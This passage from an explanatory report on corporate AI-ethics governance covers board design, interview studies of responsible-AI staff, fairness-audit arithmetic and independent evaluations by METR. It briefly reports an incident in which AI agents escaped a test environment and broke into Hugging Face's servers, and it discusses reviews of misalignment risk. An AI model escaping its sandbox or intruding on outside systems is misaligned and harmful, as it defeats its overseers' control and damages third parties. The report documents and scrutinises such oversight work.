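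The transfer requests are still informative. Given the choice, some testers preferred to stay with the researchers, even though working beside developers is supposed to put a team at greater risk of adopting their point of view.

### OpenAI in 2026

OpenAI's head of ethics, Chloé Bakalar, left the company in July 2026, less than a year after arriving from Meta. According to a Financial Times report cited in *OpenAI head of ethics Chloé Bakalar departs after brief tenure* (Ramesh, 2026), a person familiar with the role said Bakalar was OpenAI's only dedicated ethicist and the company had no plans for a direct replacement. An OpenAI spokesperson responded that AI ethics does not belong to one person or team and that several research teams consider it as they build models.

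If ethics really is part of many people's work, losing one specialist matters little, and Biddle and colleagues accept that a company can promote responsible design through its culture without an ethics office. But when everyone shares a duty, each person can easily leave it to someone else. An outsider could try to find out which is happening by asking who at OpenAI can now hold back a release on ethical grounds, and when someone last did. Either way, a company that does not plan to refill a post has shown that it can do without it, which under the theory suggests that the post had little power.

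The question of who can remove people whose job is to find problems also applies to safety researchers. On 1 October the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three of them, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate an incident in which OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers. OpenAI had asked METR, an independent non-profit that evaluates AI, to examine the incident, and Korbak was METR's technical contact.

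OpenAI said an investigation found that the three had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. It called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). The company also alleged a pattern of misconduct with several violations, but did not disclose the specific reasons or link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident (Forlini, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026).

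The researchers gave their account in a letter to three bodies that oversee safety at OpenAI. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, deny acting outside the mandates of their jobs and deny leaking a story about OpenAI's models to the press. Their individual explanations differ:

- Korbak reports hearing from OpenAI, verbally and not in writing, that the reason was the way Korbak had communicated with METR. The letter describes an investigation without precedent, for which the company was still developing its policies.
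- Wang had access to an executive's email for recruiting, and asked the IT department to remove it when it was no longer necessary. IT did not do so. Wang then opened a sensitive email by accident and told the executive within minutes.
- Balesni was working with other companies on keeping AI models' reasoning open to human monitoring. The letter maintains that board members and senior executives knew of this work, and that Balesni removed sensitive details before sharing documents.

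Balesni also wrote that OpenAI had fired the three for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests.

The two accounts conflict most directly over the rules. OpenAI calls its policies clear, while the researchers describe norms that were unwritten or still changing. The policies and their issue dates would do much to settle this, as would a record of what each researcher shared. Without them, an outsider has no good basis for choosing between the two sides. One of the three researchers may also have broken a clear rule while another did not.

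A company that gives safety researchers access to its most sensitive work must be able to dismiss someone who misuses that access. But a dismissal's effect on the remaining staff depends on what they believe happened as well as on whether it was fair. Korbak and colleagues warn that everyone at OpenAI now has to guess what is allowed. Even if OpenAI is right about all three dismissals, a cautious employee who does not know what the three people did may share less with outside evaluators than the rules permit.

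### Designing a board

Suppose the invented lender wants to replace its ethics board with a stronger one. It can start by deciding whether the board should advise or have a veto. A product team with a deadline can ignore advice. A veto prevents that, but it gives product managers a reason to describe a new model as a minor update so that the board never sees it, and executives a reason to appoint members who will not use the veto. Members may also hesitate to block a whole product over a moderate problem.

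As a middle option, the lender could let the board suspend any launch and let only the chief executive lift the suspension, in writing, with reasons and a copy to the company's directors. The chief executive would still make the final decision but could no longer overrule the board by failing to reply. The lender should also keep a list of models that launched without review, since those launches would be the sign of a selectively committed office.

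Even a veto gives a board little power if the head of lending can replace its members next month. Fixed terms help, as does a rule that only the directors can remove a member, and only for reasons set in advance. These rules also protect members who are incompetent or co-opted, so someone has to review the board's work. Letting employees or borrowers' groups nominate some members would reduce, but not eliminate, the risk of a revolt like the one at Google in 2019.

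Full-time staff rarely have fixed terms, so the lender could have an independent person review the evidence before it dismisses anyone whose job is to criticise its models. In a case like OpenAI's, this would give colleagues some assurance without requiring the company to publish a personnel file.

The board also needs its own access to information. If it reads only what the product team sends, it will seldom find what the team has overlooked or left out. The lender could give it the right to inspect data, test results and plans, and to question developers without their manager's permission. Members with this access will have to keep some information confidential, and a vague duty to do so can later be used as grounds for dismissing them. The lender should therefore also put in writing what members may share and with whom.

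Publishing the board's opinions can give its advice some of the force of a veto, because journalists and customers can then ask why the lender ignored it. But developers may become more guarded, and the lender's lawyers may worry about written criticism that a borrower could use in court. Waiting six months to publish and removing trade secrets would address some of these concerns. The lender should at least let members speak after they leave. In a 2024 open letter, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained that broad confidentiality agreements prevented them from raising concerns with anyone except the companies.

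The office's budget limits how much of this it can do. If the lender releases 30 models a year and a proper review takes 150 hours, the reviews take 4,500 hours a year, or almost three full-time jobs. One person could review ten or eleven models properly and skip the rest, or hurry through all 30. The source of the money also matters. An office that gets its budget from the head of lending each year has a reason to avoid expensive objections shortly before the budget is due. Funding from the directors for three years at a time would weaken that incentive.

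### Closeness and independence

An ethics office needs to be close to developers to learn what they are doing, but distant enough to be protected from pressure. An ethicist who sits with the developers may hear about a questionable dataset the week someone suggests it, when it is still easy to drop. But the ethicist also depends on the developers' goodwill and may start to worry about their deadlines. A board of outsiders has no such ties, but it may learn about the dataset months later, from a summary the developers wrote.

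Biddle and colleagues do not settle whether an ethics office should be close to other units or independent of them. Their centrality condition favours closeness because it requires the office's work to connect with that of other units, but they also ask how the company protects the office from interference. They mention an independent watchdog and ethicists within development teams as possible arrangements, without arguing that either works better.

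Google's 2026 reorganisation suggests that access to developers and independence are not simply opposites. The staff who objected expected to lose both. Moving an ethics office away from the developers does not make it independent if its new department also has an interest in its findings, and a division that lobbies governments has an interest in how dangerous the company's models appear. Independence depends on who controls the office's budget, appointments and conclusions, and an ethicist can work beside the developers without reporting to their manager.

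The lender could therefore divide the work, placing ethicists in its development teams to find problems and leaving decisions about launches to a board that answers to the directors. The ethicists would need the right to go straight to the board, and the ethics office, not the product manager, would have to decide their pay and promotion. Large American banks already divide responsibility for their models in a similar way. This arrangement requires extra staff, which a small company may be unable to afford.

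A company can also give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Korbak and colleagues report that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, publicly committed the company to this on 12 September 2026, promising independent evaluators ongoing access, and they urge it to keep the promise. OpenAI cannot dismiss the staff of an evaluator such as METR, although it can end their access. The evaluator also relies on OpenAI's employees to explain what it is looking at. OpenAI can still dismiss those employees, and they need to know in advance what they are allowed to tell the evaluator.

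## What staff who do this work report from inside companies

Disputes like the one at OpenAI rarely become public. Most of what outsiders know about everyday responsible-AI work comes from research interviews with the people who do it, usually with a promise of anonymity. Deng and colleagues' August 2026 review of 161 studies is the largest collection of this evidence.

They began with 45 papers they already knew, searched databases in computer science and other fields, and followed citations until they found nothing new. They kept peer-reviewed papers with evidence from people working on AI in industry and left out those that covered only the public sector. The 106 interview studies averaged 27 participants. Surveys were used in 28 papers and workshops in 26, but only three papers used contextual inquiry, in which researchers question people while watching them work, and only two ran controlled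 experiments.

Five of the review's nine authors work at Microsoft Research, and all nine had already published studies of the kind they were reviewing. Microsoft sells AI and makes one of the toolkits whose spread the review describes, so the review's positive findings deserve a little more suspicion than its negative ones.

Responsible-AI work has become more normal. In the early studies, developers found biases by accident or discussed them in "water cooler conversations". In studies published after 2023, many described established procedures for fairness testing, and a few had documentation among their performance targets. Job titles such as AI ethics specialist also appeared. Many of these comparisons are between different groups of people interviewed years apart. But Vaast, one of the researchers in the review, interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023, and they had also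 noticed a shift towards treating AI ethics as important.

More than 120 of the 161 papers report that companies often do not give responsible-AI work priority over other AI development. The complaint appears in papers from both 2019 and 2025. Companies can hire more people for this work without giving it priority, as when a lender goes from no fairness analysts to four but still launches every model on the planned date.

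The figure of 120 reflects how often researchers heard the complaint and doesn't show how many companies have the problem. Several papers may draw on the same few large employers, and asking staff about challenges prompts them to report some.

### Who agrees to talk

Staff who give interviews may differ from those who refuse. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* draws on interviews with 25 of the more than 150 people contacted. Many of the others declined because of confidentiality agreements or advice from company lawyers. It is hard to know which way this skews the results, because people with grievances may be more willing to talk, but those with the worst stories may have signed the strictest agreements.

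Interviewees are also judging their own work. An ethics specialist will tend to think that rejected advice was good, though the product team may have had a sound reason to reject it. Only four of the 25 interviewees worked in machine learning but not in ethics. One of them was a director at a large technology company that academics had repeatedly criticised for racial bias in its algorithms. The director had never needed to consult the fairness team and said that ethical problems rarely surfaced because the company was well managed.

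Staff often cannot see whether their work prevented any harm. Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer (2024), in *Minimum Viable Ethics*, interviewed 26 people who had worked on AI ethics at eight technology companies. Many could describe their tests at length but knew little about how product teams weighed the results. Interviews can therefore show how the work is obstructed, but not how many people were harmed as a result.

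The evidence is also mostly Western and somewhat dated. Only nine of the 161 papers included participants from Asia. Most of the papers examine predictive systems, such as a lender's scoring model, rather than generative AI. Deng and colleagues call for research inside OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, where the pressures may differ.

### From a deadline to a document

Interviewees in different studies describe a similar chain of events. At the invented lender, for example, the product team plans to launch a new scoring model on 1 June. Executives who have promised investors growth chose the date, and nobody has set aside time for an ethics review. The fairness analysts first hear about the model on 10 May, when it is already finished, so they have three weeks to review it before launch.

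Some staff say they are brought in late. In *The Three Obstacles Slowing Responsible AI*, an MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East article based on more than 20 interviews, a responsible-AI lead complained of being consulted "only after the product is built". A scientist at a company with well-defined ethics guidelines and release procedures told Ahlawat and colleagues about joining a major project three months before launch, with the message "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think."

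Short deadlines make tests less thorough. In three weeks, the lender's analysts can compare approval rates between groups, but they cannot find out which rejected applicants would have repaid. Getting access to the system being tested also takes time. One participant had to write programs to collect outputs from the company's own product because the product team had not provided a test version that behaved like the real one.

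A late test then tends to produce a report instead of a change to the model. Suppose the analysts find that the model penalises short credit histories too heavily. Collecting better data and retraining would take until September, so the product manager files the report and launches on 1 June. Ahlawat and colleagues found that ethics staff had far more control over measuring problems than over fixing them, because measuring does not interfere with anyone else's goals. Companies that did act in a hurry often chose quick patches. Before public demonstrations of its new products, one company introduced a list of terms to filter out, which broke some of its other systems.

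Companies can interrupt this chain. Some companies in the same study required a review before launch, and their senior leaders read the documentation closely enough to question cherry-picked data. Reviewers insisted on essential changes before release and scheduled the rest for later versions. But such procedures do not guarantee influence, since the scientist with three months worked at a company that had them.

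Few researchers have observed this work directly. For *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model*, Nahar, Yang and colleagues (2025) spent about 22 hours observing meetings and working sessions at one technology organisation. One data scientist skipped the fairness section of a template. Another team had filled in its assessment templates afterwards, solely to show clients that it had complied.

Deadlines do not fully explain this indifference, because the organisation's governance team had coached the data scientists and explained each task. When the researchers asked about a project's risks, one data scientist immediately said there were none. Nahar and colleagues suspect that staff had learned from news coverage to associate AI harm with race and gender, and so overlooked privacy or safety in projects that seemed to involve neither.

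The researchers then ran an experiment with 29 practitioners, in which some read ordinary examples of harm and others read surprising, severe stories that an AI model had generated about the practitioners' own systems. The second group spent about ten times as long looking for possible harms and found more kinds of harm. Such stories are a promising way to get people's attention, but the researchers did not track whether anyone later changed a model.

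In 2019 Metcalf, Moss and boyd reported that some companies wanted staff to "respond to, and ideally avoid, public calamities" instead of looking for bias. They thought ethics work clashed with technological solutionism (roughly, faith in technical fixes), meritocracy (faith in talented people) and market fundamentalism (faith in the market). In 2021 Rakova and colleagues blamed weak, unaccountable decision-making and a habit of choosing projects in reaction to events.

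### The personal cost

When no procedure requires a product team to listen to an ethics specialist, the specialist has to persuade the team, which takes relationships. Companies keep disrupting those relationships by reorganising. One intern in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* had three bosses in three months. The researchers also asked ten product managers they knew at large technology companies about responsible-AI teams. Six replied, and only one had heard of such a team at their company.

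Speaking up can also damage a career. Technology companies tend to promote people who meet launch dates and targets, so an employee who delays a launch may hurt their own prospects and their colleagues'. One participant, called Dave in the study, had started his company's AI ethics work. He left because he expected to discover a serious problem around a launch and would have had no protection if he reported it. Other participants said this pressure falls hardest on people from marginalised groups, who may feel a stronger duty to speak. Many mentioned Timnit Gebru, a Black computer scientist whose departure from Google in 2020 made headlines.

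Staff shortages add to the strain. In many of the studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed, people took on duties beyond their formal jobs to keep responsible-AI work going, and burned out. Some colleagues avoided the work and chose projects with more resources. *Beyond the Algorithm* (2026) describes a heavy emotional and moral burden on those who keep raising concerns about fairness.

Reviews become less thorough each time someone leaves. If one of the lender's four analysts leaves, the other three must each test a third more models in the same time. Several of the people Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed had been laid off, and one company had informally asked a volunteer to continue some of a laid-off specialist's work. These accounts do not prove that ethics staff leave more often than other technology workers, who also change jobs frequently.

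### What product managers say

Ethics specialists and product managers tend to disagree about how much power product managers have. Specialists often describe the product manager, who sets a product's priorities and schedule, as the person with the power to say yes. *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (Smith, Luka and colleagues, 2026), which Google funded, draws on interviews with 25 product managers and a survey of 303 people in product-management and related jobs about using generative AI responsibly. The managers mostly saw themselves as upholding standards that more senior people had set, not as making the ethical decisions.

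The most common difficulty, reported by about 77% of survey respondents, was that it was unclear what responsible use looked like, while 37% cited a lack of incentives. However, 27% reported no difficulties at all, so at least 4% must have given contradictory answers, and the percentages are best treated as rough estimates. In the interviews, one manager said that many people do not know what to test or why they should.

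Some managers also assumed that another team was dealing with the problem. Because so much bureaucracy came before any launch, one manager trusted that colleagues had already approved a tool as responsible. Smith and colleagues point out that if engineers think product managers decide, and product managers think executives decide, it is unclear who takes responsibility. At the lender, the model could launch without anyone having asked whether it treats immigrants fairly, even if everyone acted in good faith.

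Incentives seem to matter most for work that needs specialists and can delay a launch, such as bias testing and adversarial testing, in which people deliberately try to make a system misbehave. "Promotions and rewards are very tied to shipping stuff," one manager said. In the survey, 47% of respondents had taken steps to protect data privacy, which a manager can do alone, but only 30% had tested for bias and 14% had done adversarial testing.

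Respondents whose employers had a policy on generative AI had about 14.4 times the odds of having done adversarial testing. The difference in probability is smaller. If 5% of people without a policy had done such testing, about 43% of those with one would have, which is less than nine times the share. This does not prove that policies cause testing, because companies that already test their systems may be more likely to write policies.

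### The argument over the business case

Ethics staff who lack authority often argue that their work is good for business. One participant in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* avoids the word "ethics" and tells product teams, "I'm here to help you make a better product." At a European insurance company, the risk team estimated how many customers and how much goodwill the company would lose if the press exposed bias in its algorithms. An executive told MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East that the conversation changed after that.

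This argument is partly true. A chatbot that invents facts or insults customers is a bad product, and many of the staff Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed sincerely saw ethics and quality as much the same thing.

Critics accept that ethics teams get resources by making a business case, but worry that the business case also determines how those resources are used. Ahlawat and colleagues use the term "minimum viable ethics" for a programme limited mostly to legal risks, defects that affect many users, and public-relations crises. A manager who worked on fairness told them there was "virtually no way" to get a fix approved if it seriously hurt the product and there was no legal risk. An engineer who wanted to promote local civic content met resistance because it was too small a part of the platform to improve the product team's main metrics. Deng and colleagues cite studies in which companies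 adopted fairness tools mainly for publicity.

The lender could find support for both sides of this dispute. If a fairer model identifies 150 more borrowers a year who will repay, and each brings in $400 of profit, the lender earns an extra $60,000 a year. But if an analyst then discovers that 1,000 borrowers born abroad each pay $200 a year more than their risk justifies, correcting this would cost the lender $200,000 a year. There is no business case for the correction unless a regulator, a journalist or the borrowers are likely to notice the overcharging. An analyst who has spent years telling executives that fairness is profitable would be in a weak position to ask for a change that loses money.

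People who use the business case can reply that the alternative is often no ethics work at all. The analyst would never have seen those interest rates if the lender had not hired someone to find profitable borrowers. Resources provided for a business reason can also remain available after that reason has passed. One engineer built a way to distinguish types of sensitive content for periods such as elections, when the company was worried about its reputation, and this led to a broader project on sensitive content.

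This reply is a persuasive argument for starting with the business case, but a less persuasive one for relying on it alone, because companies can also reward ethics work directly. A Nordic energy company added "impact awareness" to the performance reviews of its AI and data teams, so a data scientist could get credit for raising a fairness problem whether or not the solution made money.

### Regulation as a source of budget and authority

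A law can make a fix worth paying for even when the fix loses money. One participant told Ahlawat and colleagues that a single lawyer can override any amount of disagreement from executives by calling something a legal requirement. Some companies had whole teams documenting models to comply with legislation, or working on fairness in ad delivery. Even the prospect of a law can help. Deng and colleagues found that companies often wrote policies, created roles and set aside money before any enforcement began.

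Privacy is a rough test of this because it has had strong laws for longer than most other parts of responsible AI. In all four surveys in the review that compared priorities, practitioners ranked privacy first. The most common practice in the survey by Smith and colleagues also concerned privacy, though protecting data may be popular partly because it is easier than testing for bias.

Regulation can narrow the work much as the business case does. Some staff said legal compliance had taken over their teams' goals and left too few people to work on explaining AI decisions or giving users more control. One felt the team was now doing the right thing for the company and the regulator, but "not for the people who are actually going to be using these products".

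Participants in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* worried about rules that treat every company alike, such as requiring all platforms to collect demographic data. They still wanted clearer legal standards. When one participant recommended fairness toolkits, engineers would ask whether the target was 80% or 85%, and often there was no clear answer.

Deng and colleagues suggest that regulators ask for fewer exhaustive reports and more evidence of what a company did about the risks it found. Under such a rule, the lender would have to explain why it launched on 1 June without resolving the analysts' finding about credit histories. The analysts could cite that requirement when arguing with the product manager, as long as the rule stayed in force.

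## What a fairness audit can and cannot show

Staff who want to change or delay a launch need evidence, and a fairness audit is often the best they have. Executives and journalists tend to summarise the result as "the model is fair" or "the model is biased", but no audit can establish either.

An audit's finding applies only to the system, data, measure, groups and date of the test. Changing any of these can change the result. For example, an audit of a hypothetical lender might find that version 3 of its scoring model, tested in March on last year's applications, approved people born abroad at 0.75 times the rate of people born in the country.

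- System: the auditor could test the model together with the credit officers who review its refusals. If their reversals raise the approval rates to 57% and 69%, the ratio becomes 0.83, which is above the usual 0.80 threshold.
- Data: the auditor could use applications from one city where most immigrants arrived decades ago and have long credit histories. The ratio there might be 0.95.
- Measure: the auditor could count wrongful refusals instead of approvals.
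- Groups: the auditor could divide people born abroad by date of arrival. Suppose a third of them arrived in the past five years, and the model approves 35% of these recent arrivals and 59% of the rest. The average is still 51%, but the ratio is 0.51 for recent arrivals and 0.87 for the others.
- Date: the auditor could repeat the test in September, after the lender has retrained the model or started advertising to different people.

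### Impact ratios and error rates

The 0.80 threshold is known as the four-fifths rule. US employment regulators apply it to race, sex and ethnic groups, and generally treat a lower ratio as evidence of disparate impact, which they call adverse impact. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) points out that the rule is not the legal standard for discrimination, so an employer with a ratio of 0.85 can still lose in court.

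The ratio also depends on whether the auditor counts successes or failures. A tool that passes 98% of men and 90% of women has a comfortable ratio of 0.92, yet it rejects women five times as often as men.

Sample size matters too. If a tool selects 12 of 30 women and 18 of 30 men, the ratio is 0.67, and chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in eight. If it selects 120 of 300 women and 180 of 300 men, the ratio is the same, but chance would produce such a gap only about one time in a million.

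An auditor can compare error rates instead, asking how often the tool rejects qualified people in each group. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and half of each group are qualified. The tool selects 40 men and 40 women, so its impact ratio is a perfect 1.0. But 36 of the selected men are qualified, compared with only 24 of the selected women, so the tool rejected 28% of the qualified men and 52% of the qualified women.

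A tool can also fail the four-fifths rule when its error rates are the same for men and women. Suppose it selects 80% of qualified applicants and 20% of unqualified ones, whatever their sex. If 60% of the men and 40% of the women are qualified, it selects 56% of the men and 44% of the women. The ratio of these selection rates is 0.79, just below the rule's threshold of 0.8.

This conflict is a matter of arithmetic. A group's selection rate is

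*s* = *tq* + *f*(1 − *q*),

where *q* is the share of the group who are qualified, *t* is the share of qualified people the tool selects, and *f* is the share of unqualified people it selects. If two groups have the same *t* and *f* but different *q*, their selection rates differ by (*t* − *f*) times the difference in *q*. That is zero only if *t* equals *f*, in which case the tool cannot tell qualified applicants from unqualified ones. When groups differ in how many members are qualified, no useful tool can equalise both selection rates and error rates.

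Error rates concern mistakes about individuals, so an auditor needs to know who was qualified to calculate them. Employers, like lenders, cannot know this about the people they rejected, and they often judge the people they hire by managers' ratings, which may themselves be biased. An impact ratio requires only how many people in each group applied and how many got through, so it is much easier for a regulator to demand.

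### How pooling can hide a failure

Suppose an auditor tests a hiring tool that an employer uses for two jobs:

| | Women selected | Men selected | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job A | 300 of 600 (50%) | 280 of 400 (70%) | 0.71 |
| Job B | 20 of 400 (5%) | 60 of 600 (10%) | 0.50 |
| Both jobs pooled | 320 of 1,000 (32%) | 340 of 1,000 (34%) | 0.94 |

The tool fails the four-fifths rule for each job but passes easily when the auditor combines the results. This happens because most of the women applied for Job A, where the tool selects most applicants, while most of the men applied for Job B, where it selects few. Job A's high selection rate raises the women's overall rate and hides their lower selection rate than men's in each job. Statisticians call this effect Simpson's paradox.

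Pooling can also make a tool look worse than it is. Suppose a tool selects half of all applicants for one job and a tenth for another, with the same rates for women and men. If 800 of 1,000 women apply for the more selective job and 800 of 1,000 men for the less selective one, the tool selects 18% of the women and 42% of the men. The pooled ratio is 0.43, although the ratio within each job is 1.

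The problem grows when the vendor of a hiring tool commissions one audit that pools many employers' data. The pool might combine a bank's graduate scheme with a retailer's seasonal jobs, and the two employers may have chosen different cut-off scores. New York City's law on hiring tools allows this pooling. Gerchick and colleagues found that readers often could not tell how much of the data came from the employer that had posted the audit. JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington all posted audits of HireVue tools that seemed to include results from the same underlying analyses. Pooling may explain the overlap, but the researchers could not confirm this.

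Researchers disagree about how far the New York rule lets employers rely on other companies' data. *Auditing Work* (2024), a study based on interviews with 16 auditors and other experts, describes using pooled data as legal only if the employer contributes some of its own. Gerchick and colleagues think an employer could in theory rely on an audit that includes none of its own data. The difference may be small in practice, because an employer that adds 200 applicants to a pool of two million will barely affect the ratio.

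Auditors have a good reason to pool data, because an employer that hires 12 people a year for a job cannot calculate a meaningful ratio from them. But auditors can publish the pooled figure alongside separate figures for every job and employer with enough applicants, and the separate figures would reveal a case like Jobs A and B.

### What a good ratio leaves open

A tool can have a good impact ratio and still be useless. If an employer picked applicants by lottery, every large group would have a ratio close to 1.0. The New York law allows auditors to use "test data" when there are too few real records, and Gerchick and colleagues found audits in which the applicants' scores came from a random-number function. The ratios in those audits don't measure how the tool treats real applicants.

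The New York law lets auditors leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, which often excludes Native Hawaiians, Pacific Islanders and American Indians. The law also requires ratios only for race and sex, so an audit can miss discrimination against other groups. In a complaint under US consumer-protection law, the ACLU (2024), an American civil liberties group, alleged that a personality test sold by the consulting firm Aon disadvantages autistic people because it measures traits closely linked to autism. Even if this is true, the test could have perfect ratios for race and sex.

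Many applicants decline to state their race or sex, so an auditor cannot place them in a group. Gerchick and colleagues calculated the range this leaves for a group's selection rate. If the tool selected *b* of the *a* applicants known to belong to a group, and *x* applicants did not state their group, the group's true selection rate lies between *b*/(*a* + *x*) and (*b* + *x*)/(*a* + *x*). Suppose a tool selected 40 of 100 known women and 45% of men, for a ratio of 0.89. If another 50 applicants did not give their sex, the women's rate could be as low as 27% or as high as 60%, and the ratio could be between 0.59 and 1.33.

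In the New York audits that disclosed how many applicants were missing, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.80 in the worst case, where all the missing applicants belonged to one group. Gerchick and colleagues consider that unlikely. When they assumed instead that the missing applicants resembled the known ones, the figure fell to 28%.

An audit of applicants also misses people who never applied, as with the lender's marketing, and people who gave up halfway. If a timed video interview leads some people with speech disorders to give up, those who finish it may do well, and the ratio will look fine.

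Finally, the ratio may not reflect how staff use the scores. For tools that give scores, auditors in New York report how often each group scores above the median. Suppose 500 women and 500 men apply, and 240 women and 260 men score above the median. The published ratio is 0.92. But if the recruiter interviews only the top 100 people, and 30 of them are women, the ratio for interviews is 0.43. A recruiter who ignores the scores would produce a different ratio again.

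### HireVue's audit and HireVue's announcement

HireVue's software scores job candidates on recorded video interviews and psychometric games. In November 2019 the privacy group EPIC complained to the US Federal Trade Commission that the company falsely denied using facial recognition (*In re HireVue*). The following spring ORCAA, a consultancy led by the mathematician Cathy O'Neil, audited one use of the software.

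ORCAA's *Description of Algorithmic Audit* (2020) covers only HireVue's ready-made assessments for early-career candidates. In the case ORCAA examined, an employer would interview the highest-ranked candidates, reject the lowest-ranked and send the rest to a human reviewer. ORCAA wrote that its review was "not a comprehensive audit", and it excluded the custom assessments that HireVue builds to predict outcomes such as sales or length of employment.

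ORCAA also found that the models predicted the scores that trained human reviewers would have given, or that candidates would have got on psychometric tests. This does not show that people with high scores do the job well. If the reviewers disliked certain accents, for example, an accurate model would reproduce their prejudice. HireVue was still studying how accents affected scores.

The audit led HireVue to let its algorithm score very short answers, such as "I don't know". The software had been setting aside about 5% of videos for a person to score because they contained too little speech, and the rate differed between ethnic groups. Very short answers were a main cause, and letting the algorithm score them closed the gap in how often each group's videos were set aside. HireVue had introduced the human check to protect groups that might suffer if an algorithm scored such answers, but it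 said it had confirmed that its training data contained enough short answers for accurate scoring. ORCAA did not state in its report whether the affected candidates then did better or worse.

HireVue (2021) announced the audit's results in January, quoting ORCAA's conclusion that "[HireVue] assessments work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues." ORCAA had written "The assessments" in a report about one type of assessment. Replacing "The" with "[HireVue]" made the conclusion sound as if it covered everything HireVue sold. HireVue said that ORCAA had examined an assessment for early-career candidates, but called this a "representative use case". ORCAA had written that the case was not necessarily representative, and that ORCAA had encouraged HireVue to choose a challenging one.

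An article that Low (2021) reposted accused HireVue of using "a partial quote and misleading phrasing" to suggest that the audit had broadly verified the absence of bias. HireVue did link to the full report, but the criticism is fair, and the case shows how a company can overstate the findings of a careful audit without changing any numbers.

HireVue's software was also changing. The company had stopped building facial analysis into new models in early 2020, but older models kept those features until their annual review. HireVue had also changed how it scored short answers and synonyms before it published the audit. Fortune's *HireVue drops facial monitoring amid A.I. algorithm audit* (2021) reported that only about 20% of HireVue's customers used the predictive scoring, while the rest had people review the videos. The audit was therefore of little use to a candidate whose video went straight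 to a recruiter.

### Who controls the audit

An auditor's independence depends on who pays, who chooses the scope, who supplies the data and who may publish the results.

The New York law requires auditors to have no financial stake in the employer or the tool's success. But an auditor who wants repeat business still has a reason to please the client, and two interviewees in *Auditing Work* worried about this. Some employers did early audits in-house, arguing that another department counted as independent. Several interviewees sold advice to the companies they audited, which US law restricts in financial auditing. One defended working closely with clients because it improved their data practices and so made a better audit possible. That is a real benefit, but the auditor may then be judging the results of their own advice.

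The choice of what to audit can matter more than the auditor's payment. A vendor with ten products could submit the one with the best ratios, and the auditor could report honestly on it. ORCAA reduced this risk by pressing for a difficult case, but HireVue chose the case.

Auditors also depend on companies for data. One interviewee described having to be "aggressive" with a vendor to get it, and confidentiality agreements hindered others. The same interviewee said that an auditor acting in bad faith could easily pick the rows of data that gave "stellar results". Another client had no data on gender and assumed that half its applicants were women. ORCAA examined HireVue's documents and interviewed its staff, but accepted the company's word that it had carried out the promised fixes.

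*ORCAA's audit of HireVue is live* (Appel, 2021) directed visitors from ORCAA's website to HireVue to download the report. Many readers would therefore have read HireVue's description of the findings before ORCAA's own.

### When an evaluator faults the evidence

METR, the non-profit that OpenAI asked to examine the Hugging Face incident, also reviews risk reports by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. These reviews cover catastrophic risks, not fairness, but the same questions about independence apply.

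In May 2026 METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic relied partly on a staff survey. METR criticised the survey's small sample and the framing of its questions, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based only on the evidence in Anthropic's report. It agreed because other evidence, including its own tests, had since shown that the model could not do such research in key fields.

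Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, reached a similar verdict for METR in October. They considered whether Anthropic's models might cause catastrophic harm by pursuing goals their developers did not intend. Their best guess was that the risk had been low in July, as Anthropic claimed, but mainly because of the models' limited abilities rather than Anthropic's safeguards. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

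A reader of this review can see that the conclusion may be right even if the evidence for it is weak. The same distinction would help readers of a fairness audit. A hiring tool with a pooled ratio of 0.94 may well treat women fairly in every job, but the ratio alone does not show that it does.

METR's October review was partly independent. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have removed any passage or blocked publication. Anthropic removed nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. That is reassuring about this review, but outsiders cannot know whether a company with a veto has blocked a harsher one.

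Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published five days before the review, promised METR access similar to an employee's and said that METR would publish its results. It also said that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess and should not depend on it financially. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), however, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative, although they could share their main conclusions about risk freely. Anthropic said it wanted to protect information that could speed up other developers. METR was allowed to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, so readers can tell how far the findings rest on evidence they cannot check.

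Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too close to Anthropic to be trusted as a check on it. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and Anthropic can withdraw METR's access. METR's published criticisms of Anthropic count against the idea that it approves whatever the company writes, but an evaluator that the company can shut out still has a reason to be careful about how often it objects.

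### The case for narrow audits

One auditor interviewed for *Auditing Work* compared the New York law to a "first pancake", which usually comes out badly but has to be made before the better ones. On this view, critics should compare a narrow audit with no audit, which is the usual alternative, rather than with an ideal one. An impact ratio is easy to calculate, and an outsider with the counts can check it. A bad ratio also gives a fairness analyst something definite to show a product manager.

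Two competent auditors with the same hiring records should get the same impact ratio, whereas METR had to judge a whole argument that another competent evaluator might have judged differently. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that people are discussing how to audit AI companies' claims about losing control of their systems before those companies make standardised claims that anyone could verify. ORCAA pointed out that human recruiters are also hard to audit because many of their decisions follow no documented procedure.

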